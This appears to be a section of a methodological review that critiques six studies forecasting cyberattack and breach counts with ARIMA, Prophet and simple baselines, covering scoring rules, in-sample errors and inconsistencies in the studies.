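The Brier score for a forecast of whether any incident will happen is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if an incident happened and 0 if not. Held and Meyer warn against using the absolute difference, which is not a proper score. If 39% of months have an incident, stating 39% every month gives an average absolute difference of 0.48, while stating 0% gives 0.39. The average Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.39. Lower is better on both measures, so only the Brier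 score ranks the correct 39% forecast above the 0% forecast.

The Brier score is less helpful when incidents are very rare. If 2% of months have an incident, forecasting a 2% chance every month scores 0.0196 on average, while forecasting no chance scores 0.0200. The log score separates the two forecasts because it gives the forecast of no chance an infinite penalty the first time an incident happens.

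## Have ARIMA and Prophet beaten simple forecasts on real attack data?

Few studies of real attacks use the baselines, rolling-origin tests and probability scores described above. The six applied studies compared here, published between 2018 and 2025, fit ARIMA, a closely related model or Prophet to attack data. None gives convincing evidence that either method forecasts confirmed incidents better than a past average or exponential smoothing. Most are also too weakly designed to show that the two methods do no better.

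### Is there a trend to forecast?

A trend model can only beat the historical mean if the counts have a trend. Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about whether the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data has one. Edwards and colleagues found no rise in the frequency of breaches between 2005 and 2015. In *Modeling and Predicting Cyber Hacking Breaches* (2018), Xu, Schweitzer and colleagues found that hacking breaches became more frequent between 2005 and 2017 and that the gaps between them were autocorrelated.

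Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With 2,253 breaches over ten years, the estimated yearly growth rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the counts are Poisson. Overdispersion makes the standard error larger, but Edwards and colleagues would probably still have detected steady growth of 5% a year.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. Edwards and colleagues included lost laptops and accidental disclosures as well as hacking. If hacking breaches rise from 40 to 80 a year while all other breaches fall from 120 to 80, the total stays at 160. The second study also covers two more years. Its finding is consistent with that of Wheatley and colleagues, whose counts of large hacking breaches grew over almost the same period.

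The studies also modelled different quantities. Edwards and colleagues modelled the number of breaches per day, while Xu, Schweitzer and colleagues modelled the time from one breach to the next. A trend can make those gaps autocorrelated. For example, if the average gap shortened steadily from 12 days to 3 over 600 breaches, and each gap were otherwise random, neighbouring gaps would have a correlation of about 0.10, more than twice its standard error of 0.04. The autocorrelation may therefore partly reflect the rising frequency, and a model that already follows the trend would gain little from modelling the autocorrelation.

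Neither study shows whether the trend is up or down today, because both end by 2017. Of the two American counts for early 2026, one rose and the other fell.

### The most that an autoregression can gain

If a series has no trend, ARIMA's advantage has to come from autocorrelation. If the counts follow an AR(1) model with autocorrelation φ and the forecaster knows its parameters, forecasting one period ahead with the model reduces mean squared error by a fraction φ² compared with forecasting the long-run mean, and by (1 − φ)/2 compared with repeating the last value.

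| Autocorrelation | Skill against the mean | Skill against the last value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

A forecaster can use whichever baseline is better, so the smaller skill in each row matters. For positive autocorrelation, it never exceeds 0.25, which is a 13% reduction in root mean squared error. Estimating the parameters from a short history reduces the gain further. Larger gains are possible for series with strong seasonal patterns or more complicated dependence, but a study that reports a large improvement over only one of these baselines may have chosen the one that is easier to beat.

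### Errors on the data used for fitting

Bakdash and colleagues had the best incident data of the six studies, with 366 weekly counts of analyst-verified malware infections. They used a Bayesian state-space model with a negative binomial distribution for the counts, which treats each count as a noisy measurement of a hidden level that changes from week to week. They compared this model with autoregressions on the previous one and three weeks.

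| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Root mean squared error in the 8 most intense burst weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space | 5.43 | 8.27 | 30.53 |
| AR(1) | 8.67 | 13.04 | 47.01 |
| AR(3) | 8.60 | 12.98 | 47.13 |

The comparison includes no simple baseline, but the published figures are enough to estimate two. The counts have a mean of 25.4 and a variance 15.29 times the mean, so always forecasting the overall mean would give a root mean squared error of 19.7. The AR(1)'s error of 13.04 implies an autocorrelation of about 0.75, which means that repeating last week's count would give an error of about 13.9. The AR(1) easily beats the overall mean, which is a poor baseline for a growing series, but is only about 6% better than repeating last week's count.

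The state-space model's error is 37% lower than the AR(1)'s. However, Bakdash and colleagues leave out-of-sample testing to future work, so both errors appear to be measured on the same weeks used to fit the models. A state-space model can use a week's own count to estimate that week's hidden level, which pulls the fitted line towards the outcome. That count isn't available when making a real forecast, so the 37% probably overstates the model's advantage in forecasting.

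The researchers classed 36 weeks, about a tenth of the total, as bursts, and these weeks account for about half of the AR(1)'s squared error. Even the state-space model missed by an average of 25 infections in the eight most intense weeks. Seasonal terms didn't improve the autoregressive models, even with seven years of data. The number of customers explained 70% of the variation in the yearly totals. A security provider that knows how many customers it will have next year could therefore use that number to forecast growth, which a univariate ARIMA model can only extrapolate from past counts.

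McRee (2023) included simple baselines in *Exploratory Data Analysis with CISSM Cyber Attacks Database*. The data are 109 monthly counts of events classed as exploitative in the University of Maryland's database, from January 2014 to January 2023. Exploitative events are mostly attacks that aim to take information rather than disrupt a service.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
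|---|---|---|
| Last value | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| ARIMA(2,1,1) | 13.6 | 18.2 |

McRee concludes that ARIMA is likely to forecast best, by a small margin. But McRee compares the three methods by their errors on the same months used to fit them, which favours the model with the most parameters. ARIMA's mean squared error is 7% lower than exponential smoothing's. ARIMA's one extra parameter could account for about 2 percentage points of that difference, and the automatic search for the best orders could account for more. A test on new months might easily reverse the ranking.

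The evidence that smoothing beats repeating the last value is stronger. Successive month-to-month changes have a correlation of −0.33, more than three standard errors from zero, so part of a jump in one month usually disappears in the next. Smoothing allows for this, and alone it achieves about three-quarters of ARIMA's reduction in squared error.

The software's scaled errors (MASE) give a different and misleading ranking, with ARIMA at 0.55, the last value at 0.62 and smoothing worst at 0.90. The software divided the smoothing error by the average month-to-month change, 15.4 events, but divided the other two by the average change from the same month a year earlier, 24.8 events. With the second divisor, smoothing would score 0.56. Because the year-earlier change is larger, repeating last year's value for the same month would have been much less accurate than repeating the latest value, so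 this series offers little support for a seasonal forecast.

The methods differ far more in their forecasts than in their past errors. For February 2023, the last-value method forecasts 23 events and exponential smoothing forecasts 44. The smoothing weight of 0.53 implies that the smoothing forecast for January was about 68 events, but the database had only 23. Some January events may have been missing because of reporting delay, which would make the last value a particularly bad starting point. The last-value method's 95% interval for February runs from −17 to 63, and the smoothing interval also includes negative counts from the third month on.

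### Forecasts of months the models had not seen

Goyal and colleagues used daily records from two organisations, A and B, for July 2017 to January 2018. The records covered malware found on computers, malicious emails received and clicks on malicious links. The researchers forecast each month with models trained on data up to the end of the previous month. This is a rolling-origin test, although it covers only a few months.

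The main measure was the F1 score. The researchers converted each day's forecast count into that many warnings and matched each warning to at most one real event within a window of about one to one and a half days. Precision is the share of warnings with a match, and recall is the share of events with a match. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the best score, from 0 to 100, for ARIMAX (ARIMA with an input signal) and for a neural network.

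| Event and organisation | Best ARIMAX score | Best neural network score |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious links, A | 19.1 | 48.0 |
| Malicious links, B | 34.7 | 50.5 |
| Malware, A | 38.5 | 49.7 |
| Malware, B | 62.2 (baseline) | 61.9 |
| Malicious email, A | 51.3 | 65.3 |
| Malicious email, B | 32.4 (baseline) | 43.1 |

In two of the six ARIMAX cases, none of the 285 available signals improved on the baseline, which used no signal. The signals included mentions of words such as "ransomware" on Twitter and in hacker forums.

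The other four cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked the best signal after seeing the scores. If 285 useless signals had independent, normally distributed scores, the best would be nearly three standard deviations above the average. Many of the real signals overlap, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Choosing a signal on the early months and scoring it only on the later ones would have avoided the problem, but with only seven months of data, both periods would have been short.

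The baseline is also unclear. The paper defines it as a forecast from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average of past counts, but calls it a "baseline ARIMA model" and elsewhere describes the baselines as models trained on past attacks alone. If the forecasts were random draws from the Poisson distribution, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be, because for Poisson counts a random draw has twice the mean squared error of the mean.

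The F1 score also works poorly on sparse data. A week without events scores zero even if the model correctly forecasts none, and the score doesn't use the forecast's probabilities. The neural network still scored higher than ARIMAX in five of the six cases. Similarly, in the later email experiment by Tavabi and colleagues, a neural network beat ARIMA unless filtering had removed most of the emails. Neither result shows how the methods would compare on a few dozen monthly breach counts, which would give a neural network very little to learn from.

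### Hourly alerts and quarterly news reports

Two studies from 2025 show how much the data behind cyberattack forecasts can differ. Наумов, Буйневич and colleagues (2025), in *Анализ и прогнозирование временных рядов кибератак на информационную систему ведомственного вуза*, studied the firewall logs of a Russian university. They describe three months of logs, but each series has 456 hourly values, which cover 19 days. The firewall recorded an average of 2,863 attacks an hour, including those it classed only as warnings.

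Unlike sparse incident counts, these counts are large, follow a daily cycle that peaks between 9:00 and 15:00, and have a correlation of 0.78 between neighbouring hours. An ARIMA model should easily beat the overall mean. But compared with a forecast that repeats the last value, an AR(1) model would probably reduce the root mean squared error only from about 1,050 to about 990 attacks an hour. A model that also used the daily cycle could do better, so a fair comparison would also need a baseline that repeats the count from the same hour on the previous day.

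The researchers applied regression, exponential smoothing, ARIMA, a Bayesian state-space model and Prophet. They assessed the central forecasts, and also used the continuous ranked probability score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score to assess the forecast distributions. For the total number of attacks, they judged the quality of several classes of model to be low. Linear regression, for example, had a root mean squared error of 1,664, while the standard deviation of the series was 1,566. A regression line can't do worse than the mean on the data used to fit it, so this error was presumably measured on hours not used for fitting.

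Naumov and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than the choice among existing methods. They also cite a study of attacks on a network of honeypots in which the most accurate method differed from one series to another. Both are reasons not to assume that a method that works on one organisation's alerts will work on another's, let alone on confirmed breaches.

*Quantifying Temporal Dynamics in Global Cyber Threats* (2025) has the opposite problem, with many events but very few periods. It describes 11,497 incidents from October 2023 to March 2025 and uses ARIMA to forecast quarterly totals, but those dates cover only six quarters. Differencing once leaves five values. For a model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term, the AICc would then add an extra penalty of 24 to the AIC, so a search using the AICc would almost certainly reject that model.

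The forecasts range from 1,782 to 2,080 incidents a quarter, all within 9% of the simple average of the past six quarters, 1,916. They could turn out to be accurate, but six quarters are too few to test whether ARIMA improves on that average.

The study also counts news articles as incidents. A language model selected articles about cybersecurity and labelled each one with an attack type, industry and country, and the study's formulas count each relevant article once. The method section does not describe merging articles about the same attack, so an attack covered in a hundred articles could add a hundred incidents to the quarter. The automatic labels also contain errors, since the dataset lists 257 countries, more than exist. The study reports statistically significant differences between quarters in attack types, industries and countries, but these could reflect changes in news coverage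 as well as in attacks.

### A yearly score in place of a count

Adeniya's dissertation describes its ARIMA and Prophet models as forecasts of how often attacks on e-commerce companies happen and how severe they are. But the models forecast the yearly average of a "risk terms score", which is higher when the written summary of an incident contains words such as "critical" or "urgent". This score doesn't directly measure damage. A year with 10 incidents can also have the same average as a year with 500, so even a perfect forecast of the score wouldn't show how many attacks to expect.

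The results in the text also differ from those in the tables.

| | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error in the text | 0.8784 | 0.7739 |
| Root mean squared error in the tables | 0.0831 | 0.0953 |
| Mean absolute error in the tables | 0.0240 | 0.0465 |

According to the text, the best ARIMA model is an ARIMA(0,1,2), and Prophet is more accurate. In the tables, the best ARIMA model is an ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant, and Prophet is less accurate on both measures. A change of units can't explain the reversed ranking, because it would scale both methods' errors equally. Prophet's forecast for 2024 also differs, at about 1.1 in the text and 0.014 in the table. The text and the tables evidently come from different runs or different versions of the series.

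The ARIMA(0,0,0) model in the tables always forecasts the historical mean. In the table of candidate models, adding an autoregressive term raised the AIC by 1.98, nearly the full penalty of 2 for an extra parameter, so the term barely improved the fit. If the tables are right, the automatic search found no useful relationship between one year's score and the next, and the historical mean had smaller errors than Prophet.

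Even this comparison is doubtful, because the two methods had different test periods. Adeniya trained ARIMA on data up to 2020 and held back 2021 to 2023 for testing. Prophet was trained on data from 1970 to 2023 and, according to the paper, validated on 2005 to 2023. It was therefore scored on years it had been trained on, which should have favoured it.

The tables also list 19 changepoints "detected" by Prophet, but this number doesn't depend on changes in the data. In Facebook's source code for the R version, a series with 25 or 26 values automatically gets 19 candidate changepoints, even if it follows a straight line. The rule is the same in Python, which Adeniya used. According to Facebook's documentation, Prophet leaves most of the candidates unused. To find real changes in the trend, Adeniya would have had to check the size of the fitted slope change at each candidate date.

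The 19 candidate changepoints are also a clue to the length of the series. Prophet would place 14 in a complete yearly series from 2005 to 2023, and its usual maximum of 25 in one from 1970 to 2023. A count of 19 would fit the longer period if only 25 or 26 of those years had any incidents.

Yearly averages can't show whether there is a seasonal pattern. Yet the results chapter concludes from the two models that severity has no strong seasonal pattern, and the final chapter cites ARIMA as evidence of pronounced peaks mid-year and during holiday sales.

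A separate test compares the severity of incidents in June, July, November and December with the rest of the year. The average score is 0.86 in those months and 0.70 in the others (p = 0.012). The test statistic, U, is 2,579,981.5, but U can't exceed the number of pairs between the two groups, which is at most 933 × 933 = 870,489 for the 1,866 e-commerce incidents. The test must therefore have used at least 3,213 incidents, so it can't describe the e-commerce incidents alone. It also compares the wording of incident reports rather than the number of attacks. The monthly counts peak in January, probably because of missing dates.

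The dissertation has some strengths. Adeniya warns that public breach data omit many incidents, tests ARIMA on three held-back years of data, and includes the table of candidate models, which is the only way to tell that the selected model was an average.

### How thoroughly did the studies test their forecasts?

| Study | Observations | Simple comparison | Forecasts of later periods | Probability score |
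|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakdash and colleagues | 366 weeks of verified malware | None | Left to future work | None |
| Goyal and colleagues | About seven months of daily attacks at two organisations | Past average with a Poisson distribution | Month by month | None |
| McRee | 109 months of public events | Last value and exponential smoothing | Not scored | None |
| Naumov and colleagues | 456 hours of firewall logs | Exponential smoothing | Apparently, for some models | Two |
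| *Quantifying Temporal Dynamics in Global Cyber Threats* | 6 quarters of news reports | None in the method section | None in the method section | None in the method section |
| Adeniya | 19 years of a keyword score for ARIMA | None intended, but the selected ARIMA is an average | 2021 to 2023, for ARIMA only | None |

Three of the six studies set out to compare their models with a simple method. Only Goyal and colleagues clearly repeated their forecasts from successive dates (a rolling-origin test), and only Naumov and colleagues scored forecast distributions. None combined a simple baseline, a rolling-origin test and a probability score on confirmed incidents. In related work, the CIRCL study of vulnerability sightings compares its forecasts mainly by eye, and Cyentia's backtest has no baseline.

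The better studies suggest that recent counts help to predict future ones when there are enough of them. Last week's infections at the defence provider helped to predict this week's, and smoothing fitted the monthly events better than the last value did. But very simple methods could provide most of that gain. There is even less evidence for Prophet, since the only direct comparison with a historical mean is in Adeniya's tables, and it doesn't involve forecasting a count.

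The three studies from 2018 and 2023 describe the attacks and defences of their time. Even the 2025 studies were published too early to test the methods on the rise in recorded attacks in autumn 2026.

Some of the missing tests would take little work. Bakdash and colleagues published their weekly counts, so anyone could forecast each of the last 100 weeks with ARIMA, Prophet, exponential smoothing and a negative binomial model, refitting all four before each forecast. McRee's code is also public, and the months since January 2023 could provide more than three years of new outcomes if the database's recording rules have stayed the same.
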